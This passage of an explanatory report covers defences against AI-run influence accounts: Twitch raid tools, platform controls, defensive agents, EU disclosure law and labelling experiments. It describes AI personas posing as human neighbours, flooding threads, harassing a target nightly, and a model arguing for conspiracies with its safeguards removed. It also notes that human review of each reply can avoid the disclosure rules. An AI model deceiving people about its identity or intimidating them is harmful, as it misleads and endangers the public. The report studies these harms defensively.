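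Twitch's checks on accounts may have worked better against the researchers' bots than its checks on message text. The bots stayed within Twitch's message limits, but Twitch repeatedly banned them, probably because its fraud detection flagged them. The researchers had to create 30 developer accounts to finish the study.

### How Twitch and its users responded to the raids

Volunteers had tools ready before Twitch did. On 14 August 2021 a developer known as Sery asked streamers for examples of raid messages. Within weeks his program, Sery_Bot, was checking chatters against shared lists of bots and offering streamers an emergency command. It later also checked account ages and scanned profile pictures for images such as swastikas. About 55,000 channels adopted it within two months.

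Another streamer, nutty, publicised a panic button that limited the chat to paying subscribers and cleared its messages. The button also changed the studio lights and posted sarcastic replies, which let the streamer regain control of the show. Other streamers recruited trusted viewers as moderators. Some volunteers joined the Discord servers that raiders used to organise, and reported them, until the raiders learned to protect those servers.

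Twitch introduced phone verification for chat at the end of September 2021. Twitch's *Securing your Chat with Phone and Email Verification* (2021) explains that a channel could require a verified number from everyone, or only from first-time chatters, new accounts or recent followers. One number could verify up to five accounts, and if a channel banned one of them, the ban applied to all of them. Twitch refused internet phone numbers because they are easy to create.

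Under these rules, a typical raid of 32 accounts would have needed at least seven phone numbers, and the largest raid that Han and colleagues found, with 222 accounts, would have needed 45. A determined raider could get that many, but would risk losing them after each attack. Viewers without a mobile phone could still watch, but in channels that required a number, they could chat only if the streamer had exempted them.

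Twitch launched its own panic button, Shield Mode, in November 2022. PC Gamer's *Twitch battles hate raids with new emergency 'Shield Mode'* describes how one click or command can restrict the chat to followers or subscribers, require verification and make AutoMod stricter. Streamers choose these settings in advance, and the channel returns to normal afterwards, according to The Mercury (2022).

Shield Mode also lets a streamer ban everyone who recently used a particular phrase and block anyone who has never chatted in the channel before. Banning by phrase works against attacks that repeat the same text, but would miss most of an attack in which a language model worded each message differently. Blocking first-time chatters would work against both kinds of attack, but would also exclude every genuine newcomer.

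### Did Twitch's measures work?

ESN's *Twitch strengthens efforts against harmful botting and hate raids* cites Twitch figures showing that reports of hate raids fell 97 per cent between their peak in September 2021 and late November 2022. Twitch credited improved machine-learning filters. Shield Mode cannot explain the fall, because Twitch launched it two days after publishing the figure.

The fall is encouraging, but it is hard to tell what caused it. Twitch had also added phone checks and sued two prolific raiders, and tens of thousands of channels had installed volunteers' tools. According to GamesIndustry.biz, reports of hateful conduct rose by 27 per cent in 2021, then declined at the end of the year after Twitch introduced phone and email checks. The timing fits the idea that the checks helped, but attacks often decline after a peak anyway, and some streamers may have grown tired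 of reporting raids. Comparing similar channels with and without phone checks would provide much stronger evidence.

Twitch's other figures measure how much it blocked or removed. The number of bots comes from Kotaku, and the message counts come from Twitch (2022).

| Figure | Period | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 million bots removed | 2021 | Doesn't show how many bots remained |
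| 75.7 million messages withheld from chats | First half of 2022 | Covers all kinds of messages, not only harassment |
| 21.3 million messages removed by moderators | First half of 2022 | Covers all kinds of messages, not only harassment |
| Reports of hate raids down 97 per cent | September 2021 to November 2022 | Starts at the peak and counts reports, not raids |

In November 2022 Twitch also said it was stopping 20,000 cases of potentially harmful automated chat a day, according to GINX TV. That suggests attackers had not given up, even if fewer streamers were reporting raids. Engadget's *Twitch will launch an improved reporting and appeals process in 2022* reports that Twitch's head of safety had already said the company would probably never eliminate the raids entirely.

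### Controls on other platforms

YouTube's live chat has controls similar to Twitch's, including slow mode, chats for subscribers or paying members only, and a queue of messages for review. On Discord, moderators can make members of a server wait up to six hours between messages, require a verified phone number, and temporarily stop new people from joining. Instagram's Limits setting, introduced in 2021, hides comments and message requests from accounts that don't follow the user or only recently started following them. On X, the author of a post can choose who may reply, such as only the people they follow or mention.

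Instagram's setting is the most useful of these against a threatening private message, because it covers message requests as well as comments. The controls on X mainly help the author of a post. Ruth could use them to stop strangers from replying to her question, but Tom could also use them to let only his three friends reply to his October traffic figures. In a group or server, Ruth would usually need a moderator's help.

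### Rate limits, new accounts and ranking

A platform can limit how often an account posts across all its discussions. With a limit of five comments an hour, an operator with four accounts would need 40 hours to post the 800 comments that could bury Ruth's question, but an operator with 800 accounts could post them all at once. The limit would also restrict Ruth, who could answer only five neighbours an hour.

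Rate limits therefore work better alongside limits on new accounts. Han and colleagues argue that Twitch might have prevented many of the raiders' tactics by restricting how fast people could create accounts and making new accounts wait before taking part. They report that a quarter of the bots first posted within two days of being created. That share is uncertain because Twitch had disabled so many of the bots that the researchers could retrieve details of only 33 from the platform.

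Operators can prepare for a waiting period by creating accounts early. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably so that they would look established when needed. Genuine newcomers can't plan ahead. If new members of the town's group had to wait a week, a resident who joined on Wednesday because of the bus lane could not comment before Thursday's vote.

Platforms can leave a comment in place but rank it lower. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms discount engagement from fake accounts when ranking posts. If an operator's accounts had liked one another's comments to the top of Ruth's thread, ignoring those likes would move the comments back down. That would counter distraction and synthetic consensus, at least for people who read only the top comments. It would not help the target of a private threat.

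The harm from demoting comments is harder to see than the harm from a ban. A resident whose comments the platform wrongly demotes may assume that nobody agrees with them. There is also little direct evidence of how well demotion works against AI-run accounts, and the platform has to identify those accounts before it can demote them.

### Removing a network

Removing accounts can counter all three aims, but it is seldom quick enough to protect a discussion already under way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian network that began targeting English speakers in the summer of 2025. Meta found and disrupted it in the last quarter of that year, before it had built a genuine audience. Such a delay may be acceptable when an operator needs to attract followers, but it would be far too long for Ruth.

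Platforms also remove genuine posts by mistake. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. That could mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items. Because the percentage is a share of all posts rather than of removals, it doesn't show how often a removal is wrong. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistakes.

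Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, has kept returning despite years of removals. It relies mostly on advertisements prepared in advance, so it shows how operators respond to removal but is not an example of live persuasion. Since late 2024 it has tried to run huge numbers of simple image advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, without building an audience. Meta says its software usually blocks them before anyone sees them.

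The advertisements stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month, and Meta does not say why. They returned in March with the same methods but a new target, Hungary, which had an election coming. By late May they were again aimed at France and Germany.

Meanwhile, the organisations behind Doppelganger had started several smaller campaigns with fake local news brands and more developed personas. These organisations include the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, and ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded. ANO Dialog's campaign before Armenia's June 2026 election had 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages and 13 Instagram accounts. About 9,600 accounts followed its Pages and 10,400 followed its Instagram accounts.

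Meta concludes that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". It also says that steady pressure lowers the quality of these campaigns and reduces their reach. But the original advertisements built no audience, whereas the Armenian campaign attracted thousands of followers, though some may have been fake. Blocking the crude method may have pushed the operators towards a better one. Even so, the operators lost time and money when their work was removed, and Meta took down the new accounts as well.

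### Warnings, notes and advance training

A moderator can pin Ruth's question to the top of the thread or warn readers that several accounts appear to be connected. A warning may make targets less afraid and bystanders less impressed by apparent agreement. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure, because learning about fake accounts can make people distrust genuine ones too.

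Crowd-written notes add corrections to misleading posts. On X, volunteers write and rate these notes, called Community Notes, and a note appears publicly only when enough volunteers with different viewpoints find it helpful. This protects against one side writing all the corrections, but it takes time. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that only a small fraction of problematic posts seemed to get a note, probably because there were too few active volunteers. They suggested that AI could draft notes for people to review.

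Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that after a note appeared, a post received about 46 per cent fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only a little more than a tenth, because so much of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Like any fact-check, notes also do little about distraction or threats.

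Training people to recognise manipulation before they meet it avoids the delay. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. When the videos ran as YouTube advertisements, viewers who were asked a question within a day were about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques. The gain is small, but advertisements can reach many people cheaply. The training may not help much against Tom, because he mostly sounds like a reasonable neighbour.

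Targets of intimidation often need practical help more than information. In *Hate Raids on Twitch*, some users suggested "love raids", in which supporters would fill a victim's chat with kind messages. Friends can also read messages on a target's behalf. Han and colleagues describe Squadbox, a system that let trusted friends screen a person's email, and HeartMob, whose volunteers sent supportive messages and helped people document and report abuse. A friend can keep threats away from the target and save them as evidence, but the friend then has to read them, and an AI agent that sends threats all night could wear out several volunteers.

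### AI that answers false claims

Conversation with a language model can weaken even firmly held false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

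Later work suggests that arguments matter more than who appears to make them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced false beliefs by similar amounts in both groups. A defensive chatbot might therefore lose little persuasiveness by disclosing that it is an AI.

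Defenders do not gain a reliable advantage by arguing for the truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. With its safeguards removed, the model was as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it. Participants also rated the AI more favourably when it promoted conspiracy theories than when it argued against them.

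These experiments paid people to take part, so they share the exposure problem described earlier. Few of Ruth's neighbours would stop reading the thread to discuss the traffic count with an official chatbot. The chatbot would also need reliable facts. It has plenty of evidence about famous conspiracy theories, but it could not check Tom's October figures unless the council had published them.

### AI shields and defensive agents

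Schroeder and colleagues propose "AI shields", tools that would flag, demote and hide suspected swarm posts, with a short explanation for each flag. If the scoring ran on a user's own device, the platform would not have to learn what that user chose to hide.

Shields could help counter persuasion, distraction and intimidation, and because they are optional, they are less heavy-handed than removal. But each shield would be only as accurate as its detector, and a swarm could abuse the pooled feedback by vouching for its own posts or reporting its opponents.

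For manipulation that gets past these defences, Schroeder and colleagues suggest watermarked defensive agents that post clearly labelled corrections. The agents could also warn targeted communities or prepare them before a campaign starts. Schroeder and colleagues call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent or promote itself. They would allow it only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation and clear labels on everything the agents post.

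Another objection is that defensive agents add even more AI-generated comments. If an operator posted 800 comments among 200 genuine ones and an agent answered each of the 800, the genuine share would fall from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. A single pinned correction would barely change it. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want agents to reply only where someone has detected and verified manipulation, and to favour precision over volume.

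Even if defensive agents are labelled, someone still has to decide who should control them. If the council ran one, it would be answering critics of the council's own bus lane, and Ruth might reasonably see it as another opponent. Her neighbours might discount even accurate corrections, as Americans did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment after being told that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Defensive agents also can't use the operator's most effective tricks, such as invented identities and false agreement, without becoming deceptive themselves, and calm corrections rarely spread as well as outrage.

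### What platforms stand to gain or lose

Platforms don't always benefit from removing fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and that users often can't tell which accounts are fake, so they don't leave in protest. But platforms have a reason to act if the problem drives people away. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to keep manipulation at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it.

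Users could see the Twitch raids, which made protest easier. On 1 September 2021, streamers organised a one-day boycott that cut activity on Twitch by up to 15 per cent, according to one outside estimate. Several streamers whom Han and colleagues interviewed still complained that Twitch was slow to provide basic protections. A boycott would be harder to organise over AI-run accounts that pass as ordinary neighbours.

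Schroeder and colleagues propose changing what platforms gain from fake activity. Platforms would pay nothing for content spread by malicious swarms, exclude synthetic engagement from revenue-sharing, and publish independently audited figures on bot traffic so that advertisers could see how much of an audience was real. These measures would do more to reduce false popularity than intimidation, because a single threatening message adds almost nothing to a platform's revenue.

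Several large platforms have also weakened some of their protections. Kapoor and Narayanan reported that YouTube, Instagram and others had relaxed their rules on misinformation before the 2024 US election. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with crowd-written notes. Meta's Oversight Board later agreed to advise on expanding the notes to other countries.

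These cuts have affected some defences more than others. Meta was still removing covert networks in 2026 and publishing details that help other companies find them. But platforms can act against fake identities more easily than against false claims, because they can remove an account like Tom's without deciding whether his traffic figures are right.

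## What does the law require, and does disclosure help?

Since August 2026, the European Union has required AI systems that talk directly to people to identify themselves. An operator can probably avoid this requirement by having a person read and send every message, and an operator who intends to deceive can ignore it. Laws against threats and harassment are older and often stronger, but few rules limit how many lawful comments someone may post. In experiments, telling people that a persuader is an AI has made little difference. Telling them what the AI is trying to do worked better in the one study that compared the two.

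### The EU rule for chatbots and agents

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system for professional purposes. Article 50(1) requires providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list social media bots and agents that can interact with people among these systems. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

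The notice must come no later than the first interaction. A sentence in the terms of service or an invisible watermark is not enough. An agent should also reveal who it is acting for. Providers can leave out the notice only if an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI. If Tom ran automatically, his first reply to Ruth would have to say that he was software and who had sent him.

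Tom's operator could probably avoid this duty by reading each reply and posting it by hand. The rule covers only direct interaction with AI, which the European Commission says excludes AI text that people have properly reviewed and sent as the main participants in a conversation, but not text that they merely could have reviewed. The University of Zurich researchers checked every reply before it went on Reddit, so the rule might not have applied to them. They might also have qualified for an exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. Police can use undercover AI agents without disclosure if a law authorises it.

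Whether Ruth must be told also depends on who counts as the provider. If an operator asks a commercial chatbot for a comment and pastes it into a thread, the chatbot's maker has to inform the operator, not Ruth. An operator who builds an agent probably becomes its provider and owes Ruth the notice, although the definition is written for providers who act under their own name, which a covert operator won't do. A developer that releases a complete AI system under an open-source licence still has the duty. One that releases only an open-weight model has no duty under Article 50, so the rule may then bind only the person behind Tom.

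### Marks and labels

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The deadline for making different companies' watermark detectors work together was pushed back further, to February 2027, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

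Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally calls for providers to mark content in several ways at once. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have accepted the code as adequate (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information.

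The code exempts short texts, and the guidelines also exempt grammar corrections and translations. Marks shouldn't contain information about who created the content, so even an intact mark on one of Tom's comments wouldn't identify his operator.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Such matters include local politics, and one of the guidelines' examples is an article about a town council's decision. None of the examples is a comment in a thread, so it is uncertain whether Tom's remarks on the October traffic count would need a label. If his profile picture is a realistic AI-generated photograph, it would probably need one, because a deepfake can show a person who doesn't exist but plausibly could.

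Deployers don't have to label text that a person has reviewed, provided the reviewer knows the subject and checks the facts, and someone with public contact details takes responsibility for publishing it. A covert operator could hardly meet the last condition. Having a person approve every comment might therefore free Tom's operator from Article 50(1) but not from Article 50(4).

The labelling rule also doesn't cover private messages or posts in small closed groups, and it doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A resident who invented Tom as a hobby could therefore fall outside it. A company that hires an advertising agency without controlling how the agency uses AI could also fall outside it. If LKM Company, the French agency with 70 invented news sites, had published its articles after August 2026, it would probably have had to label them, but its unidentified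 customers might not have had to.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies, so an agency with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain to the national authority.

### China and California

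China's labelling measures cover more of the steps between generating content and showing it to readers. Providers must put visible labels on much AI-generated content, including text, and hidden marks in file metadata. Platforms must look for these marks and warn readers about content that is, or seems to be, AI-generated. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. But the hidden marks are lost when someone copies text from a file into a comment box, so platforms still depend on honest declarations or on detectors.

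California's bot law is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote in an election. A clear disclosure makes the bot lawful. The law covers only accounts that run almost entirely without a person, on sites with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. California's later AI Transparency Act requires large developers to offer a free detection tool and to mark AI-generated images, video and audio, but it doesn't cover text.

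### Duties on platforms

A platform that only carries other people's AI content is not a deployer under the AI Act. The Commission encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the Act doesn't require them to. Their main duties come from the EU's Digital Services Act.

Article 34 of that law requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, including whether fake accounts or automated use add to those risks. Article 35 requires reasonable and proportionate measures against these risks, which can include prominent labels on deepfakes. These duties concern the platform's systems as a whole, so a platform can comply and still miss Tom. When a platform builds AI into its own service, the amended AI Act lets the Commission supervise both sets of duties, starting with the platform's risk assessment.

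The Commission has begun to enforce these rules in cases related to AI-run accounts. In December 2024 it opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough about coordinated manipulation around Romania's presidential election. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly because people could buy a blue check without X meaningfully verifying who they were. Neither case tested what a platform must do about AI systems that argue with its users.

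The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content, including threats, harassment and covert interference by foreign states, and to remove it when they become aware of it. The Act doesn't generally require adults' political comments to be true, or AI-written ones to be labelled. In the United States, federal law mostly protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

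### Laws on speakers

Most laws on threats and harassment apply whether a person or an AI wrote the message. In Britain, sending a message that threatens death or serious harm is a crime if the sender intends the recipient to fear that someone will carry out the threat, or is reckless about whether the recipient will fear this. Harassment of one person there requires conduct on at least two occasions, and US federal stalking law likewise requires a course of conduct. Laws against impersonation usually protect real people, so they would help the activist whose Telegram account the MEK-linked operators cloned more than people deceived by an invented persona, such as the father of two.

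Britain also has an offence of foreign interference, which can cover lying about one's identity to influence a political process. Prosecutors must show that the conduct was connected to a foreign power or intended to benefit one, but investigators often can't establish who an operator works for.

The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The ruling followed calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. In the United States, the ruling would probably cover an AI call to Ruth's mobile phone in her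 sister's voice, but it doesn't apply to online comments.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1): tell people they are dealing with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2): machine-readable marks | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4): visible labels | Professional deployers | 2 August 2026 |
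| China's labelling measures | Providers, platforms and users | 1 September 2025 |
| California's bot law | People who use bots | 1 July 2019 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large developers | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms | August 2023 for the first platforms |
| UK Online Safety Act, duties on illegal content | Platforms | March 2025 |
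| US ruling on AI voices in calls | Callers | February 2024 |

### An undisclosed persuader

Suppose an AI called Tom argues with Ruth in a public thread without disclosing that it is an AI. In the EU, its provider would be breaking Article 50(1) if Tom posted automatically. If a person posted Tom's replies, only the labelling rule might apply, and only to a professional operator. A hobbyist who pasted in each reply would probably break neither rule.

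California's bot law wouldn't cover Tom, because councillors deciding on a bus lane are not voting in an election. It might if the town held a referendum. In Britain, sending a message you know to be false is a crime only if you intend it to cause real harm to someone likely to see it. Inventing two children to win an argument about parking wouldn't meet that test. The AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely, which would be hard to show for a bus lane.

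### A flood of lawful comments

Suppose the operator posts 800 true, polite comments about the Christmas lights. The operator could label every one as AI-generated and fully comply with Article 50, but Ruth's question about the August traffic count would be just as hard to find, because disclosure rules don't limit the number of comments.

A very large platform would have to consider this kind of automated use in its risk assessment, and it could remove the accounts under its own rules. The council's consultation website has far too few users for those duties to apply.

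The law is more useful against comments that use real people's names. In 2021, New York's attorney general secured more than $4.4 million from three companies that had supplied millions of fake comments to a federal consultation on internet regulation. The companies' offence was to attribute comments to people who had not agreed to them. Similar laws could apply if an AI campaign used the names of real residents, as some of the supposed senders in California's dispute over gas appliances suspected, but prosecutors might have nothing to charge if it used no names.

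### An adaptive campaign of abuse

In the third case, an agent writes to Ruth every night from a new account. It tracks which messages she answers and returns to whatever seemed to frighten her. Harassment law suits this case well because it applies to a person's conduct, however many accounts they used. Someone would still have to prove that the same operator controlled all the accounts.

A single message is harder to punish because it is not a course of conduct. The stranger who mentioned what time Ruth locks up also didn't threaten to do anything, and a model can keep every message that vague.

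The operator's state of mind is also hard to prove. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threats. An operator who told an agent only to "keep Ruth away from the meeting" might deny foreseeing any threat. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh, made a similar denial. Courts could treat a careless instruction as reckless, but they would need evidence of what the operator knew about the agent's behavior.

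### Free speech, borders and missing names

Governments could close some of these gaps by requiring everyone to comment under their own name, but this would also silence many honest people. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because anonymity protects people with unpopular views from retaliation. Requiring automated accounts to be labeled as such is a smaller burden, since their operators can remain anonymous. The EU guidelines go further by expecting agents to reveal whom they act for.

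A limit on volume would raise similar problems. Legislators would have to define excessive volume without also banning a residents' association from asking 800 members to write in. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that single out speech by its subject. A government could also use a law against "distraction" to remove its critics' comments.

Rules that apply across borders are easier to write than to enforce. Article 50 binds providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, and foreign deployers if they foresee that their content will circulate there. But an EU authority has little power over a contractor for another country's security service, and it can't fine an operator whom nobody has identified. A court may order a platform to hand over account details, but these might lead only to a purchased account and a disguised internet address.

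### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

The most direct test of the EU's approach took place in the week before Article 50 came into effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot used the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Only the notice on the screen differed between groups. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with an EU label saying the content was AI-generated, and a banner that stayed up during the chat. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

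| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone had almost no effect on persuasion. The statistical test ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and nearly 98 per cent of those who saw the label remembered it. Revealing the instructions cut the persuasive effect by about half, and this fuller notice reduced estimated persuasion for all 60 policies.

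The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group said they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. The instructions did contain new information, and participants who saw them argued back more in their own minds and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so leaving early does not explain the chatbot's loss of influence.

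AI labels also did little to reduce persuasion in other experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Gallegos and colleagues, in which written arguments were just as persuasive with an AI label as without one. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found something similar in their work on conspiracy beliefs. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias did make ChatGPT less persuasive. People seem to resist more when they learn about a speaker's motives than when they learn only that the speaker is a machine.

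The experiment has limits that matter for live discussions. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas people in a real thread could see a label and scroll on. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only one model, on policies where AI had already proved persuasive. Their fuller notice disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instructions to conceal that aim, so it is unclear which part made people wary. The effect may also fade once people have seen such notices many times.

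A label might have a larger effect on Tom's persuasiveness than on this chatbot's, because the participants already knew they were talking to software, while Ruth thinks Tom is a father of two. A label would show her that he had lied about himself, and labels on all four accounts would weaken the impression that her neighbours agreed with him. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results don't settle how useful labels are in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what wrote a post.

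### Honest and dishonest disclosure

Labels can also make people doubt honest speech. In experiments by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. A resident who used a chatbot to write a clear comment in her second language could lose readers' trust in the same way. The EU's exemptions for translation and light editing reduce this risk, but a platform that labels everything its detector flags could raise it again.

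Disclosure may also harm the organisations that disclose their aims. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They may have been reacting partly to the instruction to hide the chatbot's goal, which an honest campaign would have no reason to give. Residents might judge the council less harshly if its chatbot openly argued for the bus lane. But the council would still give up some persuasive power that a rival could keep by disclosing nothing.

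A deceptive operator has good reason to omit the label or attach a misleading one. Tom could admit to being an AI but still claim to represent "local parents". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that statements of purpose should be binding and that auditors should be able to check them. In their experiment, the survey website displayed the notice regardless of what the chatbot said. A platform could do the same for accounts it already knows are automated. To do so for Tom, it would first have to find him and learn what his operator had told him to do.
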